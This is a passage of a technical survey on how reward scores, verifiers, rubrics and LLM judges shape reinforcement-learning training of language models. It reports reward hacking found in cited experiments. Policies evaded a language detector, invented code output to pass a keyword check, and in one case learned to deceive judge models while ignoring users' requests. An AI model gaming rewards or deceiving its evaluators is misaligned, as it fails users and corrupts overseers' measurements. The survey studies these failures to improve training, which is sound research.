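One remedy is to group checks and award a group's weight only if the response passes every check in it. If the sale, the trial and the motive form one group in the farm rubric, the plot-only summary scores 0.33. If the remaining two checks form a second group, the other summary scores 0 even though it explains the motive. Grouping limits how far passed checks can make up for failed ones, but it also removes credit for partial progress.

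In the medical experiment, grouping the original checks recovered a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 35.0 on the checklists and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1 on those criteria, so the weighted sum explains only part of the drop. *V-Rubrics* (2026) similarly cancels the credit for other checks when a serious fault is confirmed.

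Weights can misrepresent how much each check counts, even when the judge ranks responses correctly on every check. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge giving continuous scores may leave a larger gap between passes and failures on some checks than on others. If it gives 0.9 for a pass and 0.1 for a failure on naming the character, but 0.6 and 0.4 on explaining the motive, naming the character counts four times as much when the two checks have equal weights.

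If a needed check is missing, no way of combining the others can make up for it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a strong judge made the verdicts more reliable, but that judges without access to the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### How errors distort training

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the verifier's verdict. If the verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong responses and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random, then

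$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ +J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

With a false positive rate of $\rho^+=0.1$ and a false negative rate of $\rho^-=0.3$, wrong responses earn 0.1 on average and correct ones 0.7, a gap of $J=0.6$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves for a simplified form of GRPO that the policy improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Even when $J$ is positive, random errors can lower the final result if training time is limited. In a coding experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the policy scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. At $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

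If both error rates are known, the score $(\tilde r-\rho^+)/J$ removes the bias. In the example, an accepted response scores 1.5 and a rejected one about −0.17, so the average is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. This score is a constrained scorer when the verdict is treated as the feedback. It becomes noisy as $J$ approaches zero, and it fails if the error rates depend on features of the response.

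Many errors do depend on such features, and a policy can learn to exploit or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added deliberate errors to an exact verifier for arithmetic. False negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive words that confused the language detector. False negatives that cover a whole subject can still block progress, because no response to those questions earns a reward.

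False positives did more lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, almost every answer passed by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also stopped improving early, at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the exact verifier. Accepting any response with the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The policy had started writing code with invented output instead of doing the arithmetic correctly.

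The researchers explain the outcomes by how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. The initial error rate predicts the outcomes poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false positives at first, but worse results, than accepting them on both sides. Using the exact verifier at every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

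Not every weak verifier leads to this kind of exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on ordinary unit tests with gaps. Close to half of the reward from these tests went to programs with real bugs, but the share of false positives did not grow.

### A verifier that checks part of the answer

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when a verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy writes a correct response and $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error. The average reward is $p=p_G+p_H$, and $q=p_H/p$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness is therefore $p(1-q)$, and its rate of change is

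$$\dot p_G=(1-q)\dot p-p\dot q.$$

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 70% to 75%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 60%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 35% to 30%, even though the reward has gone up.

To find when the wrong share grows, they write $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's weights makes that group more likely fastest. Under idealised gradient ascent on the reward, $q$ grows exactly when

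$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if learning to favour correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, because more common errors contribute more to the update. In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each, the wrong share grows whenever the accepted error is more likely than the correct response.

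No one can detect this problem from the training record alone. Two tasks can have the same prompts, policy and verifier even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier returns the same rewards for both, so training produces the same record. A monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish the tasks, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer errors without also risking correct responses. The proof does not rule out a monitor that has more information about the task, for instance one that solves the problem independently.

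Moya and colleagues add the missing information through *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward and $h$ the gradient of $p_H$, estimated from the audits. Their projected audit correction subtracts a multiple of

$$v=h-\frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

from the training update. The second term removes the part of $h$ that lies along the reward gradient, so a small correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Since accepted responses are either correct or wrong, any resulting fall in $p_H$ raises $p_G$ by the same amount.

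Their language-model experiment uses a digit-replacement task. A prompt might specify that 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then give the input 121122. The correct output is 122112122121, but the verifier checks only the final 21. Every prompt also contains a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earns full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then trained it for 20 rounds, with 16 responses in each. The table gives average results on test prompts over five runs:

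| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

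GRPO almost maximised the reward while nearly eliminating correct answers. Both corrections reversed this, and the unprojected version, which subtracts $h$ itself, ended about as high as the projected one. But projection sped up learning. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts reached 85.0% after five rounds with projection and 65.6% without it.

The results with full auditing are unsurprising, because $g-h$ is the gradient of correctness. Partial auditing is the more useful test, and the projected correction needed an average of only 72 audits per run there, compared with about 293. But the experiment also favoured audits because they were always accurate, the verifier never rejected a correct answer, and the main error was an obvious one that the researchers had put in the prompt.

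## Experiments that train policies against different kinds of score

A scorer's agreement with stored labels is a weak guide to how it behaves in training, so researchers have to test scorers by training policies against them. Ideally, they train several copies of one policy on the same prompts and change only the scorer.

Experiments that compare kinds of score usually change something else too. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used a judge and a reward model of the same size, but the judge rated single summaries in one run and compared pairs in the other. Later experiments hold different factors constant, so they can show different things.

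### Equal agreement, different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether training against a judge that reasons before rating produces a better policy than training against one that rates immediately. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of human annotators. This "gold-standard" judge, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, rated about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its ratings.

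The judges without reasoning learned to output a rating directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its ratings, and then went through reinforcement learning. In that second stage, a predicted rating $\hat s$ earned

$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the gold-standard rating, and an unusable output earned −1. A judge that predicted 6 when the gold standard gave 8 still earned 0.95. This stage mainly taught the judges to produce usable output. Before it, 5 to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and afterwards less than 1% were.

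Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies against the judges. All runs used GRPO with the judge's expected rating as the reward, and about 117,000 prompts that were new to the judges. During training, which lasted up to 1,200 steps, the gold standard rated each policy's responses to 1,000 test prompts.

On stored responses, the fine-tuned judges agreed with the gold standard about equally well with and without reasoning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

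Most policies trained on a judge without reasoning eventually earned that judge's top rating of 9, but their gold-standard ratings rose for a while and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. The researchers also tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 when training the Llama policy on the largest judge, and the gold-standard rating fell at every setting.

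Policies trained on the two larger reasoning judges also received scores close to 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold-standard ratings kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Policies trained on a reasoning judge with only 1.7 billion parameters got worse late in training. Judged by the gold standard, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned was a much better source of reward than a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not, even though it agreed slightly less with the gold standard beforehand.

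### What the high ratings measured

Liu and colleagues then read responses from the best-rated policies. The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to deceive judges. In the roughly 100 responses they inspected, it consistently failed to do what users asked and instead wrote text that led a judge to rate it highly. They rewrote the instructions for the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, several times to catch the pattern, but it still missed it.

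The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard 2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On creative writing, the deceptive policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and far above what an honest 8-billion-parameter model would probably reach. It scored lower on hard prompts, at 39.1%. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

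The gold-standard rating was meant to measure true quality, but it cannot do so for a policy that has learned to fool it. The rising curves in the main result therefore show that the policy learned to exploit both the training judge and the gold standard, whereas policies trained on the other judges exploited only their training judge. The curves do not show that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking.

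The experiment still supports a narrower conclusion about judges, which is that two judges can agree equally well with a standard on stored responses but lead to very different policies. It is unknown whether training with the reasoning judges produced better answers before the deception began. Apart from the researchers' reading, every measure of quality in the experiment came from a language model.

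### Reasoning, or a closer copy of the gold standard?

Unlike the other judges, reasoning judges could think before rating and had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning, which contains much more information than its ratings. Liu and colleagues varied these two advantages in further runs. In the table, "distilled" means that a judge learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard rating of the trained policies |
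|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Worst of the distilled 8B judges |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, lower on average than high effort |
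| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Very high |

The gold standard generated the rubrics, which list criteria for each prompt. They raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but added only two points after it. Giving the judge the gold standard's criteria also did not stop the reward hacking.

Effort is how long the gold standard reasoned in the examples a judge learned from. The judges wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. More reasoning gave higher gold-standard ratings, but the low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (125,000, compared with about 165,000 for the other two).

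Three of these judges had almost the same agreement, about 86, but the policies trained against them ended up with high, middling and low scores. The judge behind the low-scoring policies had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold standard's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential and that detailed supervision of a judge's thinking may matter more than supervision of its verdicts.

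The same runs support a less favourable explanation. A judge trained to copy the gold standard's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so the same outputs would get undeserved high scores from both. A judge trained without that reasoning has different weaknesses, and the gold standard gives low scores to outputs that exploit them. This would explain why distillation mattered so much, although the success against GPT-4.1 suggests that many language models share some of the weaknesses. Human ratings of policies from several stages of training could help decide between the two explanations.

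Pairwise judging gave the same pattern. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters picked the gold standard's preferred response 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a judge of the same size without reasoning. During training, each response's reward was the share of the other responses to the same prompt that it beat. The Llama policy trained on the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3. This policy too had learned to deceive judges, so its scores reflect the benchmark's vulnerability to deception more than the quality of its responses.

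Liu and colleagues used the same annotator, source of responses, family of judge models, policies and training algorithm throughout, but they did not match compute. A reasoning judge needed as many GPUs as the policy training, and pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training. They also did not test ensembles of judges or judges retrained on the policy's latest outputs, both of which they suggest as possible defences.

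### A reasoning judge against reward models and rule-based verifiers

Mathematics allows a firmer test because a policy's final answers are right or wrong regardless of how a judge scores them. Aggarwal and colleagues used mathematics to compare a reasoning judge with existing reward models and verifiers. They call training with such a judge RLLM, short for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model.

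Each run started from Qwen3-1.7B and used the same 3,000 problems, chosen because a rule-based program could not reliably check their answers. In the first set of runs, the scorers had no reference answers. The table compares the mathematics results already given for the Qwen3 judges with those for other scorers, and adds the policy's accuracy on a separate set of physics problems.

| Source of the reward | Parameters | Mathematics | Physics |
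|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Reward model, Athene-RM | 8B | 29.8% | 13.2% |
| Reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8B | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| Reward model for mathematics, AceMath | 7B | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| Judge, Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Judge, Qwen3-32B | 32B | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Judge, gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 41.3% | 16.4% |
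| Judge, Qwen3-32B trained on the policy's solutions | 32B | 43.4% | 18.8% |

On mathematics, every judge except Llama beat every reward model. Size doesn't fully explain this, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge beat reward models more than four times as large. On physics, the differences were smaller and followed no clear order. The 32-billion-parameter judge without special training did slightly worse than the Skywork reward model.

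The most closely matched comparison in the table is between the Llama judge and the Skywork reward model, which was built on Llama-3.1-8B. The policies trained with them scored within half a point of each other on mathematics, and the judge's policy did 1.2 points worse on physics. Asking a model to write out an evaluation therefore did not help by itself. The successful judges were all models trained to reason at length, and their skill at mathematics may matter more than the form of the reward.

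The experiment also lacks a control for training data. The best judge was trained on 18,774 labelled solutions from the starting policy, and the public reward models were not trained on any of these solutions. Training an ordinary classifier of the same size as the judge on the same solutions would show how much of the judge's advantage comes from written reasoning and how much from better data.

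Aggarwal and colleagues next gave the scorers reference answers, which made it possible to include Math-Verify, a rule-based checker. They also repeated some runs on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule can check easily:

| Source of the reward | Reference answer? | Hard-to-check problems | Easy-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | No | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| Trained 32B judge | No | 43.4% | 41.2% |
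| Math-Verify | Yes | 35.7% | 39.6% |
| Trained 32B judge | Yes | 43.2% | 40.9% |

The judge beat the rule by 7.5 points on the hard-to-check problems and by 1.3 points on the others. Selecting problems that the rule has trouble checking nearly guarantees a large lead, because a policy learns little from a checker that cannot recognise correct answers. The 1.3-point lead is the fairer comparison of the scoring methods, but it could be due to chance because the competitions have so few problems.

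The policy trained with the judge did best when it trained on hard-to-check problems, without reference answers. It scored 3.8 points higher than the policy trained on easy-to-check problems with an exact rule. Developers who have the resources to run a judge that writes reasoning about every response can therefore use more training data, including difficult problems that have no answer key.

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared reward models with their all-pairs judge, Qwen3-1.7B, on open-ended conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with the judge had a length-controlled win rate of 43.9%, against 43.0% for the one trained with the Skywork reward model. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, the two policies scored 8.5% and 6.0%. But on creative writing, the policy trained with the Athene reward model scored highest at 15.8%, followed by the judge's at 14.7% and Skywork's at 8.4%.

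The judge made 56 judgements for each prompt, while a reward model gave eight scores. When the judge also gave one rating per response, the policy trained on its ratings fell behind Skywork's on AlpacaEval 2 and on the hard prompts. The judge's small lead in conversation therefore depends on much more compute. Language models also decided which policy won, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues give us less reason to trust such verdicts.

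### Checklists against reward models

A judge can also rate a response against a list of requirements drawn from the user's instruction. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared this method with reward models and with the same judge without a list.

For each of 130,000 real user instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read responses of varying quality, listed the ways a response could fail, and turned them into weighted yes-or-no requirements. The same model then rated each new response 25 times on every requirement, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as the use of a particular word, they averaged the program's result with the model's rating.

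The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction, and the scorer labelled one as better. The researchers then used DPO to train the policy on the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences. They used the same steps for every scorer, so the runs differ mainly in which pairs they kept and which response the scorer labelled as better.

| Source of the preference labels | Parameters | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
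|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 8B | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, one overall rating | 72B | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklists | 72B | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model meets the detailed requirements in an instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general conversation, and their scores here are adjusted for style and length.

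The paper's title is too strong for these results. Only checklists improved the policy on every benchmark, including IFEval, a test of format constraints on which every other method lowered the average score. But the Skywork reward model produced a better policy than checklists did on both tests of general conversation, leading by more than four points on AlpacaEval. Checklists also had an advantage on InFoBench and FollowBench, which grade a response on each requirement separately, much as checklists do.

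Comparing checklists with reward models does not isolate the effect of the checklist, because the size of the judge and the filtering method also differed. The checklist judge was far larger, and grading the responses took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. The researchers kept the response pairs that differed most on any single requirement when they used checklists, and the pairs that differed most in overall score when they used reward models.

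The two runs with the 72-billion-parameter judge come closer to a controlled test. Both used the same model, nearly the same prompt and 25 ratings from 0 to 100, but the checklist run collected 25 ratings for each requirement. The policy trained with checklists scored five points higher on FollowBench and eight points higher on InFoBench. Programs explain only part of this difference, since a policy trained with checklists but no programs still scored 73.8 on FollowBench.

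One of the paper's examples suggests why a single rating did so badly. When asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, the policy wrote one correct translation and one string of nonsense in several languages. The judge gave both an overall rating of 100. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the nonsense 0. The Skywork reward model made the opposite error on another prompt, scoring two equally good sentences containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0.

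Because DPO works from a fixed set of responses, none of these scorers had to rate what a policy wrote after hundreds of training steps. The experiment therefore shows which scorer labels pairs most usefully, but not which would resist exploitation in online training, where Liu and colleagues found the largest differences between judges. There are early signs that policies can exploit checklists too. In preliminary runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement to address the request directly.

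### Rubrics against a single rating

*Rubrics as Rewards* tests checklist-style scoring with online training. The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10. In the best rubric method, the judge gave the same kind of rating after reading criteria written for the prompt.

The main reported gain over the baseline is up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians' rubrics grade. The rubrics, however, came from a model that had read a reference answer, which the baseline judge never saw. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, makes it possible to separate the two changes:

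| Judge's instructions | No reference answer | Reference answer available |
|---|---|---|
| Rate from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Read the rubric, then rate from 1 to 10 | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Adding a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points when the judge had no reference answer and by 4.2 points when it had one. Adding a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points when the judge had no rubric. The rubric and the reference answer therefore account for about equal shares of the 12-point difference between the weakest and strongest methods. Each partly substitutes for the other, presumably because the judge can learn from either what a good answer should contain.

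The strength of the model that wrote the rubrics seems to explain little of their benefit here. Without reference answers, rubrics by OpenAI's o3-mini led to a score of 32.4%, and rubrics by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, slightly less than the best synthetic ones. A fixed list of general criteria did poorly in the main experiment, so the criteria have to fit the prompt.

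The test again resembles the training, because both grade responses against rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain over the single rating was at most 7%. This gain is much smaller, but it is better evidence that rubrics can teach something beyond satisfying rubrics. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, however, checklist scores rose while performance on physicians' key criteria got worse.

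### How far accuracy predicts the result of training

In several of these experiments, training against the more accurate scorer did not produce the better policy. Checklists were less accurate than both reward models on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, yet training against them produced the policies that followed instructions best. The Skywork reward model used in the mathematics experiment was the best public reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, but training against it raised the policy's average score by less than a point.

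*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicts how well it picks the best of several responses. Accuracy is not enough to predict how well a reward model will work for RLHF, which also depends on whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same original model. Picking the best response stays close to the benchmark's task because, unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't change the policy.

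The choice of test prompts is part of the problem. Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the model improved the policy. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted the improvement much better. A developer can therefore learn more from a small test on the prompts they plan to train on than from a large public benchmark.

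Even when a judge is tested on suitable examples, higher accuracy does not always produce a better policy. Aggarwal and colleagues' trained judge was 92% accurate on held-out solutions with reference answers, about 10 points higher than without them. But the policies trained with the two versions of the judge scored about the same, at 43.2% with reference answers and 43.4% without. In another experiment, the same researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two sets of problems. The first set mostly has numerical answers, and the second requires equations, matrices and other complex expressions. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across all benchmarks.

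| Verifier | Agreement with people | After training on numerical answers | After training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, a set of rules | 6.0% | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 82.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The agreement figures come from 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, so they make the rules look far worse than they are on ordinary answers. For complex answers, training with a verifier left the policy worse than before, even though the verifier agreed with people five times out of six. Training with the rules produced a small gain.

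Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even slight errors in a verifier can ruin training. The kind of error probably matters too, because a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. About one in six of the answers that general-verifier accepted was wrong. But the same verifier raised Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics average from 35.2% to 37.7% on the hard-to-check problems. Whether a verifier helps depends on the starting policy and the problems as well as its accuracy.

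*RoboReward* (2026) trained vision-language models to score videos of simulated robot tasks and found a strong positive correlation between their accuracy and the performance of the robot policies trained on their scores. Accuracy there meant a small average error in the score, which could be measured because the simulator supplied the true reward for every video. RewardBench measures only whether a model ranks two responses correctly. A scorer with small errors must also get the size of the gaps between responses roughly right, which Razin and colleagues found to be important for fast learning.

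## Testing hypotheses against feedback with a verifier loss

A hypothesis verifier rates candidate descriptions of the task by how well each one fits the feedback a response received, whereas the scorers in the experiments above all rated the responses themselves. *Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduced this mechanism, and Xu and colleagues revised the work for ICML 2026.

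### What the learner sees and what it must assume

In each round, the learner chooses an action $A_t$ and receives written feedback $O_t$, but does not observe the reward $r^*(A_t)$. A hypothesis $\eta$ specifies the reward $r_\eta(a)$ and the feedback distribution $f_\eta(a)$ for every action $a$. For example, a hypothesis could describe a user's tastes in film recommendation, or the rules, hidden board state and scoring in a video game. The set $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses may be very large, but it must include the true one, $\eta^*$.

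Xu and colleagues then make three assumptions:

1. The learner knows the map $\eta\mapsto r_\eta$. Given a hypothesis, it can work out how good any action would be.
2. The learner has a verifier whose loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ lies between 0, for no conflict, and 1.
3. Feedback is unbiased. If $\eta$ is true, no other hypothesis has a lower average loss on the feedback that an action draws:

$$\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a,O,\eta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a,O,\eta')\big]\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and every rival } \eta'.$$

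The learner does not have to know $f_\eta$. Predicting the exact words of a reader's complaint about the farm summary would be very hard, but it is much easier to see that "it overlooks the main character's motivation" fits a rubric that values motives. Partial monitoring, an older theory of learning from indirect signals, assumes by contrast that the learner knows how actions produce signals.

A coin example shows why the third assumption requires the lowest average loss rather than zero loss. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and each hypothesis is a candidate value for that probability. A single tails adds to the true hypothesis's loss but does not refute it. The table gives the average loss per toss for two possible loss functions, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

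| Hypothesis | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Heads 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Heads every time | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With squared error, the true hypothesis has the lowest average loss, so the assumption holds. With absolute error, the verifier would come to favour the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. The tosses are the same in both columns, so whether feedback counts as "unbiased" depends partly on the loss. A language model that rates the conflict between a hypothesis and the feedback from 0 to 1 might behave like either loss.

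### Reward models and DPO as hypothesis testing

Xu and colleagues include preference-based learning in their framework. In that setting, the feedback is a binary label for a pair of actions, and the hypothesis contains a reward function that accounts for such labels. The simplest verifier loss would be 0 if the hypothesis predicts the observed choice and 1 if it does not. Under that loss, a hypothesis that scores one of two summaries slightly higher would fit the label as well as one that scores it far higher. The ordinary reward-model loss can distinguish these hypotheses over many labels. Xu and colleagues do not add that loss to the framework, but doing so takes only a few adjustments.

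Let the action be a pair of responses to a prompt $x$, the feedback a reader's choice between them, and the hypothesis a reward function $r_\eta$. If $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the verifier loss is

$$\ell(a,o,\eta)=\frac{-\log\sigma\big(r_\eta(x,y_c)-r_\eta(x,y_r)\big)}{\log(1+e^{B})},$$

where $B$ is the largest gap that any hypothesis allows between two scores. The numerator is the loss that trains a reward model. The denominator is its largest possible value, so dividing by it keeps the result between 0 and 1 without changing which hypothesis fits best. With $B=3$, a reward function that scores the motive summary 0.8 above the plot-only summary has a loss of 0.12 if the reader chooses the motive summary and 0.38 if not. To define regret, the pair also needs a reward, such as the average of its two responses' rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

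The first assumption holds automatically because the hypothesis is already a reward function. The third holds if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, since the true choice probabilities then give the lowest average loss, which is above zero, as with the coin.

Simply capping the loss at 1 would be less safe because it can favor overconfident hypotheses. Suppose 90% of readers prefer the motive summary. With the cap, a hypothesis that predicts 90% has an average loss of 0.19, while one that predicts 99% has an average loss of only 0.11, because the cap limits the penalty for being wrong about the other 10% of readers.

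The framework needs rewards, but comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an unknown constant. Someone has to set these constants, for instance by giving one reference response to each prompt a score of zero.

DPO fixes them by using policies as hypotheses, each with the implied reward $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, under mild conditions, any reward function takes this form once a suitable constant is subtracted for each prompt. Reward functions that differ only by such constants therefore correspond to the same policy.

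Swamy and colleagues point out that their likelihood argument for preferences also applies to reward models trained as classifiers on 0-or-1 correctness labels. Each hypothesis is then a function that predicts correctness, and the label is the feedback.

Preference training therefore tests hypotheses in much the same way as the learner that Xu and colleagues propose, but it keeps only the hypothesis with the lowest total loss and optimises the policy for it. Their learner also keeps every other hypothesis that fits nearly as well, and disagreements among these hypotheses show where the evidence is too limited to decide between them. An ensemble of reward models approximates this with a few hypotheses.

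Xu and colleagues conjecture that a learner that acts on a single best-fitting hypothesis has no general guarantee of low regret, because it does not explore. However, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that when the objective includes a KL penalty, acting on the current best estimate is enough to keep regret growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The penalty keeps the policy close enough to the reference model that it continues to sample a range of responses. This regret is measured on the penalised objective, so the result does not settle the conjecture for reward without the penalty.

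Both approaches can fail if the true hypothesis is missing from the set, because some hypothesis always has the lowest loss, even when all of them are wrong. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then finds the policy whose implied choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, in a KL distance that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If most pairs differ mainly in length, the policy that fits best will get length right even if that makes it less accurate on everything else, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions will not change that.

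### How many actions it takes to learn the rewards

The three assumptions do not guarantee that the learner can learn anything. A verifier that always returned 0 would satisfy the unbiased-feedback condition but never rule out a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues therefore need a measure of how much the feedback reveals about rewards, and adapt one from the theory of learning from rewards.

That measure is the *eluder dimension*, from Russo and Van Roy's *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They imagine a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but has to tell them something new each time. The dimension is roughly how long she can continue before her position is clear.

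For example, a combination lock with three binary digits has eight possible codes, and the reward is 1 for the right code and 0 for any other. If the learner sees only the reward, each failure rules out a single code, so it may fail seven times before it knows the answer. With $L$ digits, the number of attempts grows like $2^L$, and so does the eluder dimension. Predicting the rewards is easier, because a prediction of 0 for every code is wrong for only one of them. Russo and Van Roy use a similar example to show that the usual measures of how hard a function is to predict can badly understate how hard it is to optimise.

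Now suppose the feedback also states which digits of the binary code are right. The learner tries 000 and gets the feedback "wrong, right, wrong", which only 101 fits. One attempt would be enough even for a 20-digit code, which has more than a million possibilities.

The *transfer eluder dimension* captures this difference. It asks whether two hypotheses that fit the same feedback so far can still disagree about the reward of the next action. Formally, an action $a$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if, for every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$,

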